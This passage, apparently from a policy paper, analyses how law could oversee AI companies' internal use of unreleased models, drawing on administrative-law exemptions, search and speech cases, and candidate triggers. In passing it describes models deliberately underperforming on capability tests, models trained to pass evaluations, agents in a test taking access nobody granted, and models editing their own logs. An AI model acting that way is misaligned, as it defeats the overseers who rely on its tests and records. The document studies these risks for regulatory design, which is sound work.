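Metzger and Stack also argue that courts have discouraged agencies from writing such rules, because a judge may decide that firm instructions are binding enough to require notice and comment. The Court made a similar prediction in the Utah case, though there the danger came from enforcing an agency's plans too strictly.

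Internal rules constrain an agency's leaders much less than its staff. A supervisor can discipline an inspector who skips a required step, but the rule does little if the supervisor wants to skip it too. Courts sometimes make agencies follow their own rules, especially rules that protect individuals, but an agency can usually change the rule first.

### The Richardson waiver

The best test of a self-imposed rule comes from the health department, which followed one for 54 years. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" from notice and comment, in the same clause as the management exemption. The exemption for these matters covers much of the department's work, because most of its budget goes to health care and grants.

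In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States urged Congress to repeal the exemption and agencies to stop using it in the meantime. Elliot Richardson, who led the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, agreed, and in February 1971 he told the department to use notice and comment for exempt matters anyway and to skip it for "good cause" only sparingly. Courts treated this instruction, known as the Richardson waiver, as binding while it remained in force.

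Even then, the waiver had limits, because an agency that waives one exemption can often use another. A footnote in *Lincoln v. Vigil* acknowledges that the waiver was still in force when the department ended the program for Native American children. It did not help the children, because the Court relied on the exemptions for organization and policy statements, which Richardson had not waived.

On March 3, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ended the waiver in a short notice that took effect immediately, without the department first asking for comments. According to the notice, the waiver went beyond what the Act required, imposed costs on the department and the public, and made it harder to adapt quickly to new legal and policy demands. The department's agencies and offices could still choose to seek comments.

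The first reason is true but doesn't show that the waiver was a bad policy, since the point of a waiver is to do more than the law requires. The other two are more substantial, because notice and comment takes staff time and some changes to grants are too minor to justify it. But the notice did not say how much the waiver had cost or which urgent changes it had delayed. The department could also use the good-cause exemption in emergencies throughout those 54 years.

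The immediate legal effect was smaller for Medicare than for many other programs, because a separate law requires notice and comment for most significant changes to Medicare payments and coverage. The Supreme Court enforced that law in 2019. The department can now change a research grant's terms without publishing a proposal, unless another law requires comments, and a university or clinic may first learn of the change when it reads its next award.

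It is hard to measure how often this has happened, because the department does not have to keep a list of the proposals it would once have published. Kennedy could end Richardson's promise with a notice, but only Congress can repeal the Medicare requirement.

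## Does the comparison with agencies hold for private labs?

The agencies' record is useful for AI policy only if AI companies resemble agencies in the right ways. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lawmakers exempted agencies' internal matters because those matters affect outsiders little and public procedure is costly.
2. Using AI models to build stronger models can affect outsiders a great deal.
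3. AI companies, like agencies, make the first decision about what counts as internal.
4. So the agencies' record is useful evidence about how to oversee AI companies.

Small effects and heavy burdens on agencies explain most of the exemptions. The Justice Department relied on small effects in its 1947 manual, and the Supreme Court stressed the burden on agencies when it interpreted Exemption 2 in 1976. But the exemptions also protect an organization's ability to run itself, as in the prison hiring case. A company could claim the same protection when it chooses software for its engineers. That is a good argument for exempting an ordinary coding assistant, but a weaker one for exempting a model that can start training runs by itself.

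There is less evidence that AI research automation affects outsiders than the Hugging Face break-in might suggest, because that attack came from a security test. Kwon and Casper stress that internal use is "upstream" of release, but all corporate research comes before something else. A carmaker's choice of engine affects every later driver, yet the law mostly applies only once there is a car. AI differs because a model can do harm outside the company before there is any product, and because it might pass a flaw to its successor before outsiders can test either one. Nobody has reported serious harm from a flaw passed on this way. The premise that outsiders are affected therefore rests on a risk, whereas Maryland could count the jobs it lost when the Labor Department changed its figures. This would make an effects test harder for a regulator to apply to AI.

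AI companies have even more freedom than agencies to decide what counts as internal. People harmed by an agency's decision can often ask a judge to reject the agency's label, but under California's SB 53, only the state attorney general can sue for a violation. Companies also have more to gain from defining "internal" broadly, because it keeps information from competitors as well as saving time.

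The comparison with agencies supports only a limited conclusion. Congress had already decided that agencies should generally act in public, so their record is not evidence about whether companies should have duties at all. It shows what tends to happen when a duty depends on whether something is internal and the body under that duty decides. Agencies stretched the exemptions, and courts took years to correct them. Companies' lawyers have no obvious reason to be stricter. The record somewhat exaggerates the problem, because people sue over decisions they dispute, and uncontroversial matters such as vacation policies rarely reach court.

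### Public power and private freedom

Notice and comment gives people some say in the agency rules they have to obey. Nobody has to obey an AI company, which is a good reason not to give the public a right to take part in its decisions. But a private company can still harm people outside it. The Navy's neighbors near Indian Island would have had the same reason to worry about explosions if a private company had owned the depot, and Hugging Face could not have protected itself by refusing to buy OpenAI's products.

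Companies also differ from agencies in that they can keep almost anything secret unless a law says otherwise, while an agency needs an exemption to withhold a record. Anyone who proposes a new duty for companies therefore has to justify it, and what happened at agencies is not enough on its own. But California, New York and the EU have already imposed duties on the largest developers. Where those laws delay a duty until a model is released, the delay works much like an exemption for internal use, and it is fair to ask what justifies it. The comparison is therefore more convincing as a criticism of existing laws than as an argument for passing a first law.

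### Trade secrets, theft and technical detail

Disclosure can harm a company more than it harms most agencies. A competitor could copy a research method, and a foreign government could learn which lab's weights are most worth stealing. Charnock and colleagues sort the information that developers might disclose into four categories (capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance) and weigh the benefits and risks of each. The risks vary with what is disclosed. A competitor gains less from knowing who can shut a model down, which is of little use to it, than from test results that show what an unreleased model can do. A detailed account of the company's monitoring could help an attacker avoid it.

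Companies can give some of this information to regulators in confidence, which addresses most of the concern about competitors but does not remove the risk of theft. A government office with descriptions of every leading lab's unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies, and it might have worse security than the labs. Theft could do far more damage if the government held the weights themselves, which Senator Warner's bill would send to the NSA.

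Agencies have dangerous secrets too, and Congress protected the Navy's explosives maps with a specific exemption rather than a general one for internal records. Lawmakers could protect the most sensitive facts about AI models in the same way. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could share information about internal models in exchange for energy resources and government help with security. That help would require some disclosure anyway, because the government needs to know a model exists to help defend it.

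The comparison with agencies doesn't require companies to copy notice and comment. The useful evidence is how agencies used their exemptions, and it also applies to confidential reports and inspections. Critics could fairly object that public comment on a model's weights would be useless, because the weights would tell a reader almost nothing and publishing them would give the model away. Engineers might also change the model several times during a 30-day comment period. The public could still comment usefully on policy, such as whether a model should be able to start a large training run without a person's approval.

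### The case for leaving internal use to the labs

Oversight could slow valuable research. A rule that keeps engineers from using a new model also delays the work the model would have helped with, including safety work. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next. If a lab finished a stronger model every six months, its engineers could not use the newest one for that purpose for a third to a half of the time. A short confidential report would take far less time, so the objection is much stronger against a waiting period than against a reporting duty.

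Delay does more harm when labs face competition. Fortune (2026) noted in January that supporters of deregulation tend to argue that it is necessary to keep pace with competitors, which in Washington usually means China. If a Chinese lab were only a few months behind, long waits could use up much of an American lab's lead. But the lead also depends on security, because a company that moves quickly and then has its weights stolen gives competitors the benefit of its research.

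Another objection is that the biggest companies want regulation for selfish reasons. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive rules might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

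Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", and that the effect of regulation depends on what is in it. Under SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue, for example, a business that trains only small custom models has no obligations. Sacks's point is stronger for a growing company that has just crossed both thresholds and has to build the kind of compliance team Anthropic already has. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Rules for those models would affect the companies Sacks wants to protect. But small models are much less likely to speed up frontier research, so rules on internal use can exempt them.

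Capture could also produce a law that is too weak. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, favors regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A law that lets a large company decide whether its own internal use is "extensive" may benefit that company, even though it doesn't burden startups. Worries about capture are therefore a reason to limit self-classification as well as to keep thresholds high.

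*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports Sacks's further argument that labs can slow down without Washington's permission. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him on the fears about AI: "I think this is becoming a panic". A single lab can slow down, as Anthropic did when it recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. But one lab cannot make its rivals wait, and Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

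Other AI leaders called for limits on November 30, the day Amodei published the plan. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Their support is hard to interpret, because companies might ask for rules either out of fear of their own models or to keep out competitors. Still, their support weakens the claim that the rules would ruin the leading labs.

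### When inspectors need a warrant

Companies have constitutional rights against the government that agencies lack. An inspector general can read an agency's files without a warrant because the government is examining itself, but the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) began when a workplace safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The company had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Its president, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector into the working areas without a warrant, and the Court ruled for the company five to three.

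Under the ruling, inspectors need a warrant, but it is fairly easy to get. They can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry. They can also get it without telling the company first, which keeps the inspection a surprise. The Court noted that employees remain free to report what they see at work.

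Officials who want records can often use a subpoena, a written demand that the company can challenge. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could face six months in jail. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) struck down the requirement five to four because owners had no chance to get a neutral review of the demand before facing a penalty. The Court did not question the city's power to make hotels keep the registers. Courts would probably uphold a similar duty to keep logs of internal AI use, but officials would need a lawful way to demand the logs.

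The city argued that owners could falsify their registers while a review was under way. The Court replied that an officer could guard the register until the hearing. Logs spread across a company's servers are harder to guard, especially if models can edit them. Officials could still act immediately in an emergency, such as an attack in progress, because the Constitution allows some urgent searches without a warrant.

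Courts give "closely regulated" industries less protection from searches. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars and parts. The Court upheld the search six to three and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulation. The law must also provide a substitute for a warrant by making clear to owners that they are subject to inspection and by limiting the inspectors' discretion.

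Frontier AI probably does not yet qualify as a closely regulated industry. By 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court had recognized only four in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. A new industry can qualify, though. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, the Court held that the test is ultimately how pervasive and regular the regulation is. A test based on age alone would be absurd, it reasoned, because new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could never qualify. AI companies would struggle to argue that their work is as harmless as running a hotel. But SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require documents and reports, without the licensing and regular inspections that mines or gun dealers face.

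State constitutions can be stricter than the federal one. New York's courts rejected the *Burger* exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), according to a note on Louisiana State University's copy of *New York v. Burger*. New York's new AI office may therefore need a warrant or subpoena even if federal law someday stops requiring one. Oversight of internal use is still possible, but unless a company consents, the law has to give it a way to challenge a demand, which takes time. Most businesses consent, and Anthropic has already invited outside evaluators.

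### When disclosure becomes compelled speech

A company can challenge a reporting law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel private speech. An agency has no such defense when Congress orders it to publish a manual.

Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require disclosure of plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the services on offer. Courts disagree about how far this ruling applies beyond advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the law would probably force the companies to express opinions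 on contested questions.

A company has a stronger legal objection to publishing its opinion on how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe than to reporting that the model exists, when employees started using it and which systems it can reach. Requirements to report confidentially to a regulator may be easier to defend than requirements to report publicly, but confidentiality alone does not guarantee that a requirement is lawful.

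### Research exemptions in other industries

Other dangerous industries offer a rival comparison. Stix and colleagues examined how US law treats products that companies use or test before selling them, and concentrated on biological agents, chemicals and pesticides because accidents with them can spread quickly and be hard to reverse:

| Product | What a company may do before ordinary sale | Main condition |
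| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous biological agents, such as Ebola virus | Possess and use them | Register with the health department first and submit plans for security, biosafety and incidents |
| New chemicals in research | Make small quantities solely for research | Assess the health risks and warn people who may be exposed |
| New chemicals in test markets | Supply a limited amount to a limited number of people | Persuade the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the risk is not unreasonable |
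| New pesticides | Test an unregistered product | Get a permit from the EPA, using the results of earlier safety tests |

Under US drug law, a company can study a new compound in the laboratory without applying to the Food and Drug Administration, but it must apply before testing the compound on people.

This comparison avoids several objections to the comparison with agencies, because these rules apply to private companies, which have trade secrets and constitutional rights. The rules on biological agents cover companies, universities and government agencies alike. When the thing itself is dangerous, it matters little whether its holder has public power.

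The comparison also has weaknesses. Stix and colleagues chose cases where the law regulates a product before sale, so their survey cannot show that such regulation is normal. They also describe what the rules require but not how companies have used the exemptions. The agencies' record is much better on that point because it includes decades of disputes over what the exemptions covered.

The exemption for chemical research would be a poor template for AI. A company can use the exemption without notifying the EPA, and at first it decides for itself whether it has kept to "small quantities", meaning no more than is reasonably necessary for the research. It loses the exemption if it uses any of the chemical for a commercial purpose other than research and development. If lawmakers copied that rule for AI, a lab would lose the exemption when a model began handling customer service, but could keep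 it while the model helped build a stronger one. Yet research may be the most dangerous use of an AI model, whereas it is usually the safer stage for a chemical because fewer people come into contact with it.

Both comparisons suggest that an exemption should depend on how something is used now, not on its original label. The Labor Department's unemployment figures stopped being an internal matter when Congress used them to allocate funds, and a research chemical loses its exemption when a company puts it to commercial use. Both comparisons also support early review. The EPA sees safety data before a pesticide test begins, whereas the Transportation Security Administration asked for comments on body scanners only after it had bought them.

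Agencies generally have to consult the public, while a pesticide company has to satisfy a specialist regulator that can refuse permission. The pesticide approach suits unreleased AI models better, because a regulator can examine confidential test results that the public cannot see. But it gives outsiders no way to notice when the regulator is too trusting. This matters because lawsuits by outsiders exposed many of the agencies' mistakes.

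## What should bring internal use under oversight?

Every duty on internal use needs a trigger, and its wording affects how long a company can argue that the duty doesn't apply yet. The five main candidates are public release, "extensive" internal use, computing power, measured capability, and function, meaning what a model does inside the company and what it has access to.

Kwon and Casper describe a trade-off between functional and mechanical triggers for oversight. A functional trigger might apply when a model does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. It targets the right models, but regulators can't easily check what the company tells them. A mechanical trigger is a numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power. It is easier to check and harder to game, but it may cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

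### Three invented models

Suppose one large developer has three models:

- A test checkpoint of a new, unreleased frontier model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Every night, evaluators switch off its safeguards, run safety tests on isolated computers and discard its answers.
- A coding assistant that the company already sells. Its 3,000 staff users keep the normal safeguards on, and an engineer approves each change to the code.
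- A self-training model that only a team of 12 uses. The company first trained it with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and retrains it every day. It can start training runs, including its own next one, without asking anyone.

A regulator should worry most about the self-training model and least about the coding assistant. The test checkpoint falls in between, because nobody relies on it but it would have no safeguards if it got out.

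### Public release

Release is the easiest trigger to verify because anyone can see that a company has put a model on sale. But it misses everything that happens before launch, and a company can avoid it by never releasing the model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that not releasing a model may not keep a company outside the EU's AI Act.

Brinton would instead let labs use only publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could then examine every model before it helped build another, and the self-training model would need a new public release every day. But Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that even three to nine months of public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to a lab's research tools. A company could also release a restricted version of a model, then let the same weights control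 its computing cluster. And the rule would encourage companies to release models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back because it could endanger others.

### Extensive use

Only the company has full records of how much its staff use a model. Without access to them, a regulator must rely on the company or a whistleblower for this information. The company can call early use a pilot or split it among several teams.

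Other vague words have the same problem. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "large-scale" internal use, and a survey in Future of Life Institute's *Internal Deployments* (2025) asked companies about safeguards for "broad internal deployments". Lawmakers could replace the adjective with a number that an auditor could check, such as 100 employees with access. But counting people is a poor way to measure use when the model does most of the work itself, and this threshold would still miss the self-training model with its team of 12.

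### Computing power

An auditor can check training compute against a company's records of its chips and training runs. But a model trained with less compute can still be dangerous if it has enough permissions. A company can also stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on a larger model's answers, which transfers some of the larger model's ability using less compute. Charnock and colleagues point out that giving a model more computing power when it runs can raise its capabilities far beyond what one would expect from its training compute.

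Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which training the law counts. Suppose each day's retraining adds 10²³ operations to the self-training model. SB 53 adds later training to the original run, so the model would cross California's threshold of 10²⁶ after 200 days. It would never cross the threshold if the law counted only the original run.

Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on inference, the computing a model does when it runs. This would cap how much a company could use a model before it had to comply. If the three models are the same size, their inference compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) they process. Suppose the limit is one trillion tokens:

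| Model | Tokens per day | Time to reach the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding assistant | 15 billion | 67 days |
| Test checkpoint | 1 billion | 1,000 days |
| Self-training model | 100 million | About 27 years |

The figures are invented, but they show how a limit on inference could cover the safest of the three models first. A better limit would also count the computing used by any training runs a model starts.

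### Measured capability

A capability trigger tracks the risk more directly, and any evaluator with enough access to the model can check it. But the company has to test the model before anyone knows whether the trigger applies, so it can delay oversight by testing late. It could also test a version with fewer tools, or train the model to pass the tests. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that the model might deliberately underperform.

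Vague thresholds make oversight easier to avoid. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. This would help, but a precise threshold can still be hard to apply, as METR found when it tried to estimate whether Anthropic's progress had doubled.

Delaney and colleagues propose bringing an internal model under oversight if it poses a higher risk than any of the developer's public models, for instance because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. This would exclude the coding assistant and include the test checkpoint. It would probably also include the self-training model, since nobody has to approve its training runs. One drawback is that a company could reduce its duties by releasing a riskier model, which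 would raise the baseline.

### Function

Charnock and colleagues base their functional definition on "privileged tasks": AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a rule along similar lines that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

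Lorica asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves the process of building AI) would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or only one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Both agents would be doing tasks that Charnock and colleagues list as privileged. So would a coding assistant if engineers used it on training code, which suggests the list is too broad to determine when any demanding duty applies.

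A functional trigger is easier to verify than Kwon and Casper suggest, provided that the law lists specific permissions and inspectors can see the records. A company's computer systems record whether a model can change training code, read weights or start a run, and an inspector could compare those permissions with the logs. The company's settings should also show whether the usual safeguards are on. Whether the company "relies" on the model is harder to check because it is a matter of judgment.

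If oversight depends on a list of what a model is permitted to do, a company could try to avoid it by having an employee approve every training run without reading the details. To prevent this, the law would have to count approval only when the employee had enough time and information to refuse. The list would also miss access that a model obtains without permission.

### How the triggers treat the three models

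| Trigger | Test checkpoint | Coding assistant | Self-training model | Who can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public release | No | Yes, since its launch | No | Anyone |
| "Extensive" use | Probably not | Yes | Arguable | The company |
| Training compute above 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes, if its training was large enough | After 200 days, or never | An auditor with the company's records |
| Measured capability | Depends on the results | Depends on the threshold | Depends on when the last test took place | An evaluator with access to the model |
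| Function | Yes, because its safeguards are off | Yes, if reliance counts | Yes, from the first day | The company; an inspector can check permissions |

Function is the only criterion that clearly covers the self-training model from the start. A law based only on permissions and missing safeguards, without reliance, would exclude the coding assistant if it could not act on sensitive systems without approval.

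Lawmakers could combine mechanical and functional triggers, using computing power to decide which companies the law covers and permissions to decide which of those companies' models need attention. This would exempt small businesses but still cover a small model with dangerous permissions at a large lab.

### Harm during a test

Exempting the test checkpoint because nobody uses its answers would be risky, since the Hugging Face break-in began in a security test. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that AI experiments last summer also led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. They argue that the law should cover how companies develop and test models, because the harm came before any third party had access to the models.

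A release trigger would have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the break-in. OpenAI could have argued that a test doesn't meet an "extensive use" trigger. A capability trigger might have applied too late, since the test was meant to measure how capable the models were. A trigger based on a list of permissions would have missed the break-in because the agents took access that nobody had given them. But a trigger based on reduced safeguards would have applied before the test began, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards.

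An exemption for testing should depend on how well the company has isolated the model, not on whether it calls the work a test. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) calls for safeguards to cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". But it is difficult to define "risky" in a way that a company can't interpret in its own favor.

### Evidence from the agencies

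Agencies have repeatedly stretched exemptions that depended on a label. They withheld large numbers of documents as "internal management", and the Transportation Security Administration described body scanners as a way of running a checkpoint. The evidence for this practice is strong because it covers several agencies over decades, but it gives little indication of how often it happens. Exemptions for "research" or "testing" would give AI companies similar opportunities.

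An effects test is harder to evade. Judges ruled against the agencies over the scanners and Maryland's jobs money because they looked at what the decisions did to people. An effects test is also less predictable, since the D.C. Circuit moved from asking about "substantial impact" to asking about value judgments, and lawyers could not be sure which effects would count. The evidence that effects tests are slower is weaker. Both disputes took years, but much of the delay in the scanner case came after the ruling, and a dispute about a label might have taken just as long.

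The most serious effects of AI research automation are still only risks, so a model's permissions are a useful substitute for observed effects when deciding whether its use needs oversight. Permissions indicate what the model could do to outsiders.

Narrowing one exemption can also push activity into another. The Defense Department turned to another exemption after *Milner*, though the evidence from other agencies is mixed. If lawmakers defined "extensive" strictly, companies would likewise have a reason to call more of their work testing or research. Lawmakers should therefore write those exemptions together.

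### When labs classify themselves

There is a good argument for letting companies make the first decision about when internal use needs oversight. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the technical expertise, and relies on government to verify their claims. A regulator would struggle to write detailed criteria for models it has never seen.

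SB 53 is weak on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is fair, given how little state officials can demand.

Companies' own promises are often too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising in a young field, but the paper also found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them. This is more serious because SB 53 enforces whatever the frameworks promise.

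Labels also affect what the public sees. According to a California Assembly analysis, one change to the bill removed risk assessments for models used "for internal purposes" from the public disclosure requirements. A company that has to assess one model for both internal use and release may therefore prefer to put its most worrying findings in the internal assessment.

One remedy for self-classification is to make companies write down their reasons whenever they decide that a duty does not apply, as US agencies must when they skip public comment for good cause. An investigator could then compare those reasons with the logs, and the company could not invent a better reason after an accident.

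### How many small updates make a new model?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large initial training run, and everything the provider later builds on that run counts as the same model, no matter how many updates follow. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI developers, quotes this rule. The rule stops a company from escaping its duties by renaming a model, but it doesn't specify when a changed model needs another assessment.

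Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily throughout February while adding tools. By March its abilities may be very different, although the company could reasonably have called each change minor. If the company has also split the system into variants, one assessment may cover models that the assessors never examined.

Small gains add up quickly. If the self-training model improves by 1% a day on some measure, its score doubles in 70 days and reaches about 2.4 times the starting level after 90 days (1.01⁹⁰ ≈ 2.4), when a quarterly report might be due. If the company compares each version only with the previous day's, it never sees a change larger than 1%.

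Researchers have proposed several ways to decide when a new assessment is due:

| Proposal | What prompts a new assessment or report | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's template | Each doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for efficiency gains), new tools, access for new teams, or significant internal operations | The company |
| Delaney and colleagues | A change that undermines the previous argument for safety, with a report due in 14 days, or three months since the last report | The company, except for the quarterly deadline |
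| Charnock and colleagues | A significant change in use, or 90 days, whichever comes first | The company, except for the 90-day deadline |

METR's template is the most specific and would require a quick test before a company gave a model a new tool. Delaney and colleagues would not let a single new tool or bug fix trigger oversight by itself, which is more practical for a model that changes daily. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to define "significant", and that companies could rush their reports if they had to write them often. They see fixed deadlines as easier to enforce, but a report every 90 days would come too late for the self-training model.

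The best rule would require the company to compare each model with the last assessed version, instead of with the previous version. The company would keep a copy of the assessed version and regularly run the same tests on it and the current model. An outside evaluator could repeat the comparison, so the company would not make the final decision on whether a change was material. The evaluator would need some tests the company had not seen, in case the company had trained the model on the others. The company would also have to keep a record of the model's permissions, because a new permission can make a model more dangerous without changing its test scores.

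The agencies' record is little help here. The judges in the Maryland case said that truly routine corrections could remain exempt, but that leaves open how to treat a hundred corrections that are each routine.

### When a trigger is too broad

A trigger based on missing safeguards would affect safety researchers more than most other staff. They often need helpful-only models, and some train small models to deceive people in order to study how deception develops. Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks includes alignment and safety research.

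A rule that required a report on every model variant could produce more reports than regulators could read. If 200 researchers each created five experimental variants a week, regulators would receive 1,000 reports a week, and they might miss one about a dangerous model among hundreds about harmless ones.

Delaney and colleagues would let a company report only on the riskiest of several similar models and explain why its argument covers the others. The law could also exempt small models on isolated computers if the models cannot reach the company's main systems or contribute to the next frontier model. A researcher could then study a small deceptive model without filing a report, but would lose the exemption by connecting the model to the company's training cluster.

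Heavy paperwork could also backfire, as McGarity feared it would at federal agencies. Researchers might stop keeping records of their small variants, which would leave investigators with less evidence after an accident.

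## Would reports, inspectors or waiting periods close the gap?

The agencies' record suggests four questions to ask about any design for overseeing internal use:

- Does it reveal models the regulator didn't know about? The Labor Department changed Maryland's unemployment figures by telegram, and the state had to find out for itself.
- Can outsiders check what the company tells them? The FBI gave Congress figures on its national security letters that were too low, and an inspector general had to correct them.
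- Can anyone stop the use? Airports kept using body scanners for years after a court ruled that the government had skipped a required step.
- Who can end the arrangement? The health secretary ended the 54-year-old Richardson waiver with a short notice.

### What a useful report would contain

California and New York require confidential summaries of companies' internal-use risk assessments, but a summary covers only the assessments a company has chosen to make. Charnock and colleagues would instead ask every company the same questions:

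| Category | What the company would disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research; the share of internal computing that goes to running them |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without a person steering them; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how |
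| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, logging and other safeguards; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; which behaviors the company watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

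They would start with four items they consider useful and easy to provide: the behaviors a company watches for and its planned responses, the differences between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews.

The share of changes under human review is probably the most useful of these to a regulator. A company can calculate it from its own records, and it would fall as models took over the work. If it dropped from 80% to 20% in a year, a regulator would know to ask questions, even if the company's risk assessment was reassuring. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this figure may belong in private reports because it could expose weaknesses in oversight.

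They propose a short public report and a fuller private one for regulators or trusted evaluators. They prefer a separate report, at least every 90 days, to a section in a system card. A system card covers the model the company is releasing, so it could leave out research that did not contribute to that model.

The list leaves out how many internal deployments are active and how long each has been running. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for this but gave it lower priority, which is surprising because it is the information regulators lack. Companies would have to compile an inventory of their internal models to write the reports anyway, so handing it over would take little extra work. Each entry could be one line with the model's identifier, the date staff started using it, the number of users and its permissions. An inventory is also harder to misrepresent than a risk assessment,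 because an inventory that omits a model is plainly false, while an optimistic judgment may not be.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. But a false record can be used against a company only if someone discovers that it is false. Amodei conceded in September that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

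Public reporting could also discourage companies from looking closely at their own practices, since they might have to publish what they find. The question about how a company has tried to defeat its own safeguards partly addresses this, because a company that has not tried would have to say so.

Outside access makes reports more credible. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR report from May 2026, the first to assess the risks of internal use across several companies. Four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, let METR use their strongest internal models for it, though each could have refused. Even a verified report cannot stop a company from using a model, only inform someone who can.

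### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

The proposal quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly and to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin training it or using it internally. The proposal is stricter than SB 53, which leaves the timing of internal reviews largely to each company's framework. If the law also required companies to send the assessments to a regulator, the regulator would learn about new models before anyone used them.

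Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would also have to test the models. Licensing improves on the White House accord, which lets each company pick its own auditor without any check that the auditor is independent. But a company might still choose the most lenient licensed tester, so the regulator should assign testers to companies.

The law would also require every frontier company to accept evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee. The evaluators would assess whether the company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports all three requirements but thinks the plan as a whole does not go far enough.

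### What inspectors general can teach evaluators

"Employee-like" access could be narrower than it sounds, because most employees cannot see everything. In 1978, Congress let inspectors general see "all records", but government lawyers still found exceptions until Congress overrode them in 2016. A law on AI evaluators should name the records they can see, including the inventory of models, permission settings, training logs and unredacted risk reports. It should also bar labs from citing trade secrecy to refuse access, and give evaluators the right to run unreleased models themselves.

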